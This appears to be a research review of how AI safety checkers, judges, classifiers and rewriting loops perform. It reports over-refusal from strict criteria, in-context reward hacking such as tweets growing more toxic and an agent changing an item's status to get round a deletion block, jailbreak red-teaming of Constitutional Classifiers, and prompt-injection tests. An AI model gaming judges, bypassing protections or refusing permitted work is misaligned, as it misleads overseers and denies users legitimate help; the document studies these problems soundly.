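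Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, fool at least six of eight language model judges. When wrong answers are this convincing, a majority vote can do more harm than good. If each judge has a 60% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, a large enough panel will approve it almost every time. Voting also makes the approval of good answers more certain. With resampling, it makes the delivered answers worse when it multiplies approvals of wrong answers by a larger factor than approvals of right ones. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

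The value of an additional checker depends on what it catches that existing ones miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the AI company Anthropic has its model Claude assess each conversation right after replying. The check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The 78% figure measures agreement with another model, not accuracy. The check has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of its value.

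### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N selection always returns an answer: the one that the judge scores highest out of N. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good answer that the judge scores highly, but also the chance of finding a bad answer that it overrates.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is an unsafe answer that the judge scores above every safe one. With N = 10 drafts, the system delivers such an answer 1% of the time. With N = 1,000 it does so 63% of the time, and with N = 5,000 more than 99% of the time. A judge that is right about the other 999 drafts can still make the system almost always unsafe when N is large. Iyengar proves more generally that, as N grows, the chance that the delivered answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores.

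Picking the highest-scored answer can also increase over-refusal. A judge that scores only harmlessness may give its top score to a plain refusal, and sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one will be a refusal.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation against reward models, which score answers and are often trained on human preferences. As they optimised harder, the reward model's score kept rising, while the answers' true quality peaked and then fell.

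A simple mathematical model does not predict that fall. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow a standard bell curve, with correlation ρ between them. As Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show, the expected quality of the chosen answer is then

ρ × (the expected highest score among N answers).

A judge with ρ = 0.5 gives half the improvement of a perfect judge, but quality still rises with N as long as ρ is positive. Quality can fall only if the judge's errors are worse among the highest-scored answers than this model assumes.

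Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a fall in a simulation with 60 tasks. Each task was to find a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic steps, and a candidate's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. One verifier ran each candidate program. Another was trained on 1,000 labelled examples to predict a program's quality from its length and steps, without running it.

A randomly chosen program had an average quality of 0.079. When the verifier that ran the programs made the choice, quality rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. The scores the learned verifier gave its choices also kept rising, but their true quality peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, only slightly above that of a random choice.

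The collapse did not recur in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. A weak learned verifier's choices levelled off, scoring 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096, a difference that could be due to chance. A stronger learned verifier's choices kept improving, from 0.056 to 0.357, but they fell from 94% to 59% of the quality that a perfect verifier achieved, so much of the extra search was wasted.

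Reddy M and Karmakar also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs and had language models judge the programs without running them. When Haiku was also the judge, its choices reached about 84% of the best achievable quality at N = 2 but only 73% at N = 32 on one set of tasks. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell only from about 86% to 82%, which could be chance. These percentages can fall even while the chosen programs improve, so they do not show a collapse like the one in the small simulation. But on 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, the weaker judge gave at least one very poor program a high score, even though nobody had asked the generator to fool the judge.

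### Blocking systems tested by outsiders

Anthropic has had outside testers attack a blocking system called Constitutional Classifiers. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the generator writes it and can stop it partway (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

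Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

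Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. Blocking suits this job better than resampling until approval. By the approval formula, a resampling system with the same miss rate and no false alarms would have given harmful answers to about 24% of these attacks, even if all the prompts had been equally difficult.

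People did better than the automated attacks. In a public trial of the improved system in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants then got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It helped that an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them.

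The grader was a held-out language model that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It made mistakes, such as declining to grade about 1% of submissions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe that uses little compute reads the generator's internal activations. It screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two ordinary classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for the two scores using the same exchanges, which may make the result look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

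The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
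| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design requires about 1% more computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, compared with 23.7% more for the 2025 system. Its safety advantage over the two intermediate designs is less certain. At the rate found for two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one in the final design is no real evidence of an improvement.

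Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,700 hours of testing, but that may partly reflect who they were and what tools they used. Participants in the paid programme also found none for the two-classifier design, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that an automated system from Anthropic has since beaten human participants in nearly every test of safety classifiers, so human testing may understate what automated attacks can find.

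## Critique and rewriting of the answer

Resampling fails on prompts for which the generator almost never writes a safe answer, because every new draft starts from the same prompt. A critique adds to the generator's input, so a model that puts dangerous instructions in nearly every first draft may still remove them when the critique identifies them. This requires the critique to be correct and the generator to follow it, and someone still has to judge whether the new answer is safe.

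### What each model sees

Most rewriting loops have four steps.

1. **Draft.** The generator reads the user's request and writes an answer.
2. **Critique.** The critic reads the request, the answer and a written rule, and describes how the answer breaks the rule.
3. **Rewrite.** The generator reads the request, its own answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.
4. **Recheck.** A checker reads the new answer, sometimes along with earlier drafts and comments. If it approves, the loop stops. If not, the loop returns to the critique step.

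The original version, in *Constitutional AI*, leaves out the recheck. One model does the other three steps in a single conversation, so it can see the request and its answer when it writes the critique, and can also see the critique when it writes the new answer. The researchers then put the new answer directly after the original request and remove everything in between. The result looks like an ordinary exchange, so the same steps can be run on it again.

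"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" had a model critique and rewrite its answer to every request four times, regardless of what the critiques contained. Each round used a rule drawn at random from a list of 16, some about harm in general and some about specific kinds of harm. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a new answer, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

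The researchers ran the loop on 182,831 prompts that people or another model had written to provoke harmful answers, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The loop did not stop when a critic approved an answer, so the results do not have the built-in perfect score described earlier.

### How much the critique adds

*Constitutional AI* scored the rewrites for harmlessness with a separate preference model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. These scores rose with each of the four rewrites, while helpfulness scores from a similar model fell. The researchers also read samples and found that the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see.

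The later rises in score are weak evidence. The paper warns that preference models become less reliable at high scores, and the later rewrites score in that range. The harmlessness model was also trained on the choices of people who probably favoured evasive answers, so a rewrite could have scored higher by being evasive. However, the researchers found that the rewrites they read were rarely evasive.

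Human judgements provide some indirect support. Crowdworkers chose between two models' answers during conversations. They judged the model trained on the rewrites less harmful than the helpfulness-trained model that wrote the drafts, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers also tried telling the model to remove harmful content without first writing a critique. Small models did better with a critique. For large models, it made no noticeable difference, although scores with it were always slightly higher. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were still generally less harmful than its drafts. Much of the benefit for large models may therefore come from the instruction to remove harm rather than from the critique. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might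 make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported more that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

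Invented faults do more damage in an automatic loop, where no person can throw out a bad comment. If a critic wrongly objects to a safe answer, the generator may delete a useful warning or turn the answer into a refusal. The critic's false alarm prompts a particular change to the answer, in addition to wasting a draft as a verifier's would.

### When the judge's scores rise and the readers' do not

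The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, introduced at the start of this report, is the clearest demonstration that a rewriting loop can raise its judge's scores without producing text that people rate more highly. They put 23 college application essays written by people through five rounds of feedback and rewriting. GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays in one version of the experiment, and GPT-4 did both in the other.

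The researchers also varied how much of the conversation the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 overall and for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

Three human annotators graded every essay using the same scoring guide. All were native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and each first had to pass a trial round on essays of known quality. No annotator saw two essays from the same series, so nobody could reward an essay for being better than its previous version.

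With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After rewriting, the judge's scores were much higher than the annotators'. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In the other categories, the annotators' scores stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds.

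When GPT-3.5 was the held-out judge and did not see the conversation, its scores stayed close to the annotators'. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the author and judge simply share blind spots, because a blind spot in the model should have affected both judges.

The conversation clearly mattered, but the study does not establish how. The gap between judge and annotators was statistically significant only when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. A judge might raise its scores because it can see that the author followed its advice, but that should happen whenever the judge can see earlier rounds, regardless of how many the author sees. However, there were only 23 series in each combination, so the study could have missed a smaller gap when one saw three rounds and the other saw one.

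GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores as judge exceeded the annotators' in the middle rounds, but the annotators' scores were rising by the end. The experiment measured essay quality, not safety, and both models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how large the gap would be in a current safety loop. They do show that an in-loop judge's scores can rise while quality falls, even when neither model is being trained and both follow the same written standard as the human graders.

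It also supports the fresh-session review that *Cross-Context Review* proposes. If the judge scored the final text lower in a fresh session, that would suggest the conversation had inflated the original score.

### Harms that the feedback does not measure

*In-context reward hacking* is reward hacking that happens while a model responds to feedback, without any change to its parameters. In the essay experiment, the judge incorrectly assessed the quality it was supposed to measure. A feedback loop can also improve the quality being measured while making something else worse.

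Alexander Pan and colleagues (not the team that studied essays) described this problem in 2024. When they had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. In *LCO* (2026), Wan, Chen and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. They scored each version with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, and counted the series of rewrites in which toxicity tended to rise. If rewriting had no effect on toxicity, it would tend to rise in about half of the series.

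| Model | No safeguard | Model checks its own tweets | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 74% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69% | 60% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 58% | 53% |

Without a safeguard, the average trend was upward for all four models, and each increase was statistically significant. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, the reverse of the essay result, possibly because a more capable model is better at finding what attracts attention and the feedback included no instruction to avoid insults.

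The middle column comes from a loop similar to those in the previous section. After each rewrite, the model checked whether its own tweet was harmful and wrote a safer one if it answered yes. This helped Llama but made almost no difference for GPT-4. A yes-or-no check may miss gradual change, because each tweet can be a little nastier than the last without any counting as harmful.

In LCO, the method Wan and colleagues propose, the model first lists safety rules specific to the task. At each step, it then produces several candidates, combines the best, alters the worst and picks from the enlarged set. On the tweet task, Perspective API both scored the candidates and supplied the results in the table. Because it was an in-loop judge for LCO, some of the measured improvement could come from outputs whose toxicity it misses.

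Testing each part separately makes the finding more credible. Toxicity rose in 42% of the series when GPT-4 only listed the rules, with no detector choosing among candidates, and in 61% when it used only the search guided by the detector. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the model about the harm in advance, and the detector was an independent measure of that part because it had not helped choose the outputs. The drawback, at least for GPT-3.5, was that its tweets no longer gained engagement consistently when it only listed the rules.

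Wan and colleagues also tested agents that used simulated tools. In one task, an agent had to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. When the system blocked the deletion of a protected item, the agent tried to get around the protection by changing the item's status. GPT-4 judged the behaviour unsafe in 22% to 33% of runs without a safeguard, depending on the model, and in 4% to 7% with LCO. (The paper's main table gives 7.0% for LCO with GPT-4, but a second table gives 0.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) GPT-4o, which is closely related to the judge, had helped to choose the agents' actions.

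Self-checking also reduced unsafe behaviour here, from 22% to 7% of runs with GPT-4. But its helpfulness score fell from 7.6 to 4.2, so the agent may have become safer largely by doing less.

The evidence that feedback itself made these agents unsafe is weaker. GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 10% to 32% when the researchers allowed up to two simulated errors in a run, but it was 8% with up to three. GPT-4's rate never rose above the 10% it had with no errors. The tweet results are better evidence that repeated feedback can increase a harm that nobody is measuring.

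### Insecure code, scored by an outside tool

Safety tests of a critique-and-rewrite loop are more convincing when the scorer had no part in the rewriting. *INDICT*, by Le, Zhou and colleagues, tested such a loop for computer code and deliberately kept the scoring tools out of the loop.

INDICT has two critics, one for safety and one for helpfulness, both built on the same model as the generator. The safety critic reads the task, the code and a summary of the discussion so far. The helpfulness critic reads the same material and the safety critic's latest comment. Both can look things up with tools such as web search. The generator receives only a summary of their discussion. Giving it the full discussion instead made its code slightly less safe and much less helpful. After the generator revises its code, the system runs it, and the critics can use any error messages in further comments. The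 whole process takes three to four times as long as writing the code once.

A static analyser, a program that searches code for known patterns of weakness, then scored the final code using rules for more than 180 patterns. One test used 500 programming problems that each came with a secure and an insecure solution, which can also be used to test the analyser. The table shows the share of programs in which the analyser found no weakness. The model CommandR served as both the generator and the critics.

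| Language | Known insecure | Known secure | CommandR alone | CommandR with INDICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 35% | 83% | 31% | 75% |
| C# | 63% | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| Java | 84% | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| JavaScript | 88% | 90% | 85% | 96% |
| PHP | 93% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 73% | 89% | 77% | 90% |

If the labels are right, the analyser passed 73% of the insecure programs, a recall of 27%. In Java, JavaScript and PHP, it passed insecure programs about as often as secure ones, so a high score in those languages is little evidence of security.

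The analyser could distinguish the two in C++, where INDICT produced its largest gain, from 31% to 75%. That gain accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in the average. Two Llama 3 models also improved most in C++, one from 43% to 91% and the other from 63% to 98%. The loop did not receive the analyser's verdicts, so it could not search for code that would evade the analyser's rules. These results are good evidence of a real improvement in C++, but weak evidence of one in the other languages, apart from C#.

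The critiques also seem to have helped beyond prompting another attempt. When Le and colleagues repeatedly told the generator to improve its previous code without any critique, the gains were very small. However, that instruction did not mention security, whereas the instructions for direct rewrites in *Constitutional AI* listed harms to remove. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o-mini, the safety score was 78% without a loop and 91% with INDICT. Simpler self-critique methods that told the model to attend to both security and helpfulness scored between 80% and 87%. Part of INDICT's advantage may therefore also come from telling the model to attend to security.

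The evidence is weaker for requests to help with an attack. CommandR's share of harmless answers to requests for help with cyberattacks rose from 20% to 73%. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was harmless, and the critics could also use GPT-3.5 as a tool, although they did not see its verdicts. Refusals counted as harmless, and these tests included no comparable set of innocent requests, so they don't show whether over-refusal increased.

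On HarmBench, the share of CommandR's answers rated harmless rose from 24% to 52%, averaged over direct requests and five kinds of attack. The loop had no access to the HarmBench classifier that rated the answers. But that classifier did little better than guessing in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and in *Know Thy Judge* it missed many more harmful answers after a change of style. Rewriting changes style as well as content, so some of the 28-point gain may come from the classifier missing more harm in the rewritten answers. Even if the ratings are correct, almost half of the answers were still harmful.

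### A medical loop that graded itself

*Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains than INDICT's, but the loop's own checkers measured those gains. The study used 900 prompts from MedSafetyBench, a collection of medical requests designed to draw out unsafe or unethical answers. DeepSeek R1 and Med-PaLM, a model trained for medicine, each served as the generator.

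Two other models checked each answer. Llama 3.1 scored it from 0 to 9 for violations of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and Phi-4 gave it a risk score from 1 to 5. The system merged their assessments and stopped if both scores were 2 or lower. Otherwise it wrote a short plan for the generator, which revised its answer. The process ran for at most five rounds.

With DeepSeek R1, 94.2% of the prompts met the stopping rule, ethics violations fell by 89%, and 92% of risky answers moved down to level 1 or 2. All of these figures come from the same two checkers, and the third follows almost entirely from the first because the loop kept rewriting answers until they were at level 2 or below. The share of answers above level 2 fell from 70% to 5%, which means about 93% of the risky answers moved down, within a percentage point of the reported 92%. This calculation does not depend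 on whether the checkers rated the answers correctly.

An answer can also move from level 4 to level 1 on the risk scale by dropping all of its advice, including correct advice, because level 1 is for answers with no actionable medical guidance. Recommendations that call for a clinician's advice are rated level 3. The plans included instructions for the generator to avoid claims about diagnosis and treatment. Leaving out advice may be the right response to many of these prompts, but in an emergency, omitting a necessary step can be dangerous. The study did not measure whether the final answers were still useful.

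The figures for rounds are also inconsistent. Ghafoor and colleagues report that 848 of DeepSeek R1's answers met the stopping rule, but their breakdown by round adds up to all 900. The breakdown also gives an average of 2.1 rounds, while they report 2.34. They acknowledge that their checkers' judgements are not ground truth and say that clinicians need to validate them. Until then, the study shows that the two generators can usually satisfy these two checkers within five rounds, but it can't show how much safer the answers became.

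### Feedback written as a formal rule

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to make the feedback more exact. A language model breaks a safety rule into simple factual questions. For an agent handling a suspicious prize email, these might be whether the agent clicked the link, whether the link led to an unknown site and whether the agent warned the user. The model answers the questions from the record of the run and writes the rule in Dafny, a programming language that supports mathematical proof. An automated solver then checks whether the facts break the rule.

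The solver does not make mistakes in logic, but the verdict is still wrong if the language model misreads the record or leaves out an important question. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tests for agents that use tools, FormalJudge's verdicts matched those of a panel of three strong models on only 72% to 84% of runs, depending on the agent. Ordinary language model judges matched the panel less often.

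In the rewriting experiment, an agent that failed the check received the Dafny rule, the facts that broke it and a short explanation before retrying the task. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters went from 34% to 74%, and one with 7 billion went from 31% to 49%.

Formal feedback did much better than any of the ordinary feedback, but the paper is inconsistent about whether ordinary feedback helped at all. Its introduction says that none of the ordinary language model judges produced any improvement. In the detailed results, Claude's score fell with the plainest model feedback, but rose to 83.5% when the judge had examples to follow and to 85.5% when the judge reasoned step by step.

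The main account of the experiment does not name the scorer. According to the appendix, a model called ShieldAgent gives the final pass-or-fail verdict on each attempt before the system writes its feedback, and the loop continues until the attempt passes or the rounds run out. ShieldAgent also appears to have supplied the reported scores. The panel of three models would have been a better test, but the paper describes using it to measure how well FormalJudge detects unsafe runs, not to score the rewritten ones.

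This makes the figure of 99.8% hard to interpret, because retrying until a judge approves also lets through outputs that the judge approves by mistake. The comparison between kinds of feedback is more informative. If ShieldAgent scored them all over the same number of rounds, extra attempts alone would not explain why formal feedback did better. But precise feedback could have helped the agent satisfy the checker without becoming safer. For example, an agent told that it failed for lack of a warning can add one and change nothing else.

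Refusals could also account for some of the gain. The agent should refuse about 40% of the benchmark's tasks and can complete the rest safely if it takes care. The paper reports the rewriting results only as safety scores, so an agent that started refusing the remaining tasks would look safer without having learned to do them safely.

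## Rewriting the prompt from a checker's feedback

The loops in the previous section rewrite one answer at a time, so a mistaken objection spoils only that answer. When a system instead uses the checker's objections to edit the generator's standing instructions, a mistaken objection changes the instructions for every later answer.

If the checker of the personal-data reports looks only for names, for example, the new instruction may tell the agent to remove names without mentioning birth dates. False alarms can also do lasting damage. If the checker wrongly objects to totals for small towns, the edit may tell the agent to leave those totals out of every report. But people can read a prompt, so they can inspect an edit before it takes effect and restore the old version if it causes trouble.

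### The steps of prompt revision

Most of these systems follow roughly the same procedure.

1. **Run.** The generator answers a working set of requests under the current prompt.
2. **Collect failures.** The system gathers the answers that the checker rejected, along with any comments.
3. **Propose.** Another model, the optimiser, reads the failures and the current prompt and proposes an edit.
4. **Gate.** The system scores the old and new prompts on a second set of requests. It keeps the new prompt if the scores meet the acceptance rule and otherwise rolls back to the old one.
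5. **Repeat.** The system returns to the first step until its budget runs out or the scores stop rising.
6. **Test.** The developers score the final prompt once on a third set, which no earlier step has used.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading version that keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single one. In each round, GEPA runs one prompt from the pool on a small batch from the working set. A model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and rewrites the instructions. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole second set. GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that did best on at least one case, so a prompt that solves a rare case can still be chosen as a parent despite a low average. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average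 on the second set.

Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than a method that retrains the model's weights. Most of the tasks, such as competition maths, have answers that a program can check, so the result shows that prompt revision can work when the score is reliable.

### Lucky edits

The third set is necessary because the gate favours prompts that score high on the second, and some high scores are luck. In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), a search raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on the set it used to choose prompts, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the test set. Often more of the gain carries over. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the second set and 5.2 on the third.

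*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares such gains with what chance alone would produce. On online comments labelled for toxicity, the best of 36 prompts improved the accuracy score for the worst-served group by 0.019. If all 36 had been no better than the starting prompt, the highest-scoring one would still have gained about 0.027 by chance.

A gate that accepts any rise in the score can keep many useless edits. *PACE* (2026) reports that such a gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, but 72% to 100% of them were not improvements when the researchers rescored them with the agent's randomness turned off. Gates that required statistical evidence accepted fewer than one edit per run. The useless edits lowered the smallest agent's accuracy on new cases by about five points but did the largest agent no net harm. *SAGE* (2026) also treats the gate as a statistical test, to avoid edits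 that are "lucky rather than better".

Even a working gate may contribute less than it seems to. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which checking one proposed edit per round did not significantly improve on accepting every edit, but choosing the best of five edits did. Most of the benefit therefore came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

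These studies measured accuracy, which a bad edit usually lowers. A safety gate also has to catch rare harms. If an edit makes 1% of answers unsafe, testing it on a second set of 100 requests will turn up no unsafe answers 37% of the time.

The same problems arise when a loop tunes the checker's own prompt. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 software directories until it matched the reference score exactly 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched exactly only 51.9% of the time.

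*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter gate for checkers. The developer sets a maximum share of attacks that the checker may miss. The gate accepts a prompt only if held-out data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that its miss rate is below that maximum. Among the prompts that qualify, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests. Showing with 95% confidence that even a single prompt has a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss. The guarantee also depends on correct labels and on future attacks resembling the held-out ones.

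### Changing the safety criterion during use

*MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) describes a loop with no gate. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written safety criterion and rewrites it. Another model, the meta-critic, then reads the exchange and rewrites the criterion for the next request. The meta-critic is always told that the last critique was insufficient, so it expands the criterion even when the answer was fine.

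In one run, the criterion began as "Safety and harmless". After one exchange it was a full sentence about protecting people and discouraging illegal activity, and after ten it required the model to "unequivocally reject" actions that break the law or threaten well-being.

Gallego tested the method on 52 jailbreak attempts that used role-play. He compared it with a system prompt asking the model to be harmless, and with a critique and rewrite that followed fixed instructions. Llama Guard 3, which had no part in the loop, rated each final answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share it rated safe.

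| Model | System prompt | Fixed critique | MetaSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3, 405B | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Hermes 3, 8B | 38% | 52% | 81% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 4% | 76% | 86% |
| Mistral, 7B | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Mixtral, 8x7B | 33% | 92% | 95% |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | 12% | 93% | 98% |

The gains over a fixed critique are large for two of the smaller models, but only two or three attacks for three of the others. Llama Guard 3 was a fairly good choice of judge, since it missed few harmful answers in *Know Thy Judge* and did not become more lenient when the style changed. But it rates refusals as safe, and Gallego did not measure over-refusal. A criterion that drifts towards "unequivocally reject" could well increase over-refusal.

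It is also unclear how much the continual rewriting matters. The biggest change to the criterion came after the first exchange, when it grew from a few words to a sentence. Freezing the criterion after ten requests gave almost the same results for every model except the smaller Hermes. One careful sentence written by a person at the start might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

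Gallego also tested MetaSC on eight tasks of ten items each, covering honesty, secrets, moral dilemmas and other subjects. Another outside model, Prometheus, rated the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.46 with MetaSC, 4.26 with a fixed critique and 4.17 with only a system prompt. No people rated the answers in either test.

### Repairing a prompt without a judge

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, replace the judge's verdict with a calculation. For each case, they write one reply that follows the policy, y⁺, and one that breaks it, y⁻. They then measure how much more likely the generator is to produce the good reply than the bad one, given the prompt x. The *margin of safety* is

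M(x) = (1/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻ | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply. Dividing by length keeps a longer reply from looking less likely merely because it is longer. A positive margin means that the model favours the good reply.

The method tests each sentence of the prompt by deleting it. If the margin rises by more than 0.2, the sentence was making a violation more likely, and the method removes it. It also adds candidate sentences, one at a time, to a minimal version of the prompt and adopts those that raise the margin by more than 0.15. Finally, it applies all the edits together and keeps them only if the full prompt's margin rises by at least 0.1.

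In one case, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. The good reply declines and the bad one gives four digits. The sentence in the prompt that most favoured the bad reply stressed urgency, and the one that most favoured the good reply protected personal information. Deleting the urgency sentence, strengthening the protective ones and adding a statement of policy raised the good reply's margin over the bad one by 14.41. By the formula, that would multiply the average odds per token by nearly two million, which is implausible, so the figure may be a total over the whole reply.

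Tang and colleagues report higher margins on new wordings of all five cases they tried. But they reran the whole repair for each new wording, and the last step discards any repair that doesn't raise the margin. This selection meant the margin could never fall, and a similar selection explains why a loop's checker approves its final answers. A fairer test would repair a prompt once, keep it fixed, and have an outside judge read the answers it produces.

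The method avoids the risk of fooling a judge, but it depends on two fixed replies. A model could become less likely to produce one particular violation and still leak the number in other words. The experiments used a single model with one billion parameters and did not measure whether the repaired prompts remained useful. Unlike a judge's overall score, though, the method shows which sentence caused a change.

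### Enmo Safety

The most complete test of prompt revision for safety is *Enmo Safety*, from Intel (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026). It presents a wrapper for models that a company can use but not retrain. The wrapper uses keyword rules to estimate the risk of each request and add guidance to the safety prompt. If the risk is high and the reply looks like step-by-step instructions, the wrapper replaces it with a refusal. It also puts outside documents between tags and tells the model to treat them as data, to stop *prompt injection*, in which a document contains instructions meant to take control of the model.

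In each round, an optimiser reads up to eight failures and proposes one change to the rules or the prompt. Automatic checks reject proposals that are too long or contain phrases such as "always comply". The gate then compares the old and new versions on a second set, with 20 items from each of six public benchmarks. It accepts a change only if unsafe answers do not increase, refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two rates falls. A separate test set is not used in this process.

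The first version was developed on Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 11 distinct proposals, the mechanical limits stopped five and the gate stopped four, including two that would have increased unsafe answers. Both accepted edits encouraged the model to refuse less. The evidence for them was weak because, judging by the reported rates, one cut refusals only from ten to eight out of 30 harmless requests, and the other cut unsafe answers only from one to none out of 90 attacks.

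The first of these edits instructed Haiku not to refuse requests on general legal grounds if they fell outside a list of harms. Misinformation was not on the list, and Haiku began to write persuasive political falsehoods that it refused to write without the wrapper. The gate had not caught this. On the test set, Haiku's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 2.7%, while the injection success rate fell from 8% to 0%.

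The same wrapper did worse on a second model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Harmful compliance rose from one of 75 answers (1.3%) without the wrapper to eight (10.7%) with it. The hand-written starting version had already raised the rate to 5.3%, so the automatic edits account for about half of the increase. Across all 150 test items, results got worse on ten and better on four, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.3-Codex had not been refusing harmless requests on this test set, so the permissive edits could do little to help.

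GPT-5.3-Codex had also proposed the edits for Haiku. It appears to have judged Haiku's answers as well, because Khan and colleagues used only two models and always had each judge the other. That would make the first results for Haiku an in-loop score. Haiku, which did not propose the edits, appears to have judged the answers that showed the increase in harm.

### Faults in the judge

For the second version, Khan and colleagues completed the list of harms and ran the gate on both models. They also restricted permissive clauses to requests with no detected sign of harm. On new test items, Haiku's unsafe rate on attacks fell from 3.1% to 0%, but GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 4.5% to 5.4%. Marking outside text, with no safety prompt, did as well for Haiku (0%) and better for GPT-5.3-Codex (2.7%).

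The injection tests asked the model to summarise a message containing a hidden instruction. When the researchers read the failures, they found that the judge had counted some summaries as obeying the instruction when they only mentioned it. After they corrected these errors, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no injections under any condition, so most of its apparent improvement had come from the judge's mistakes.

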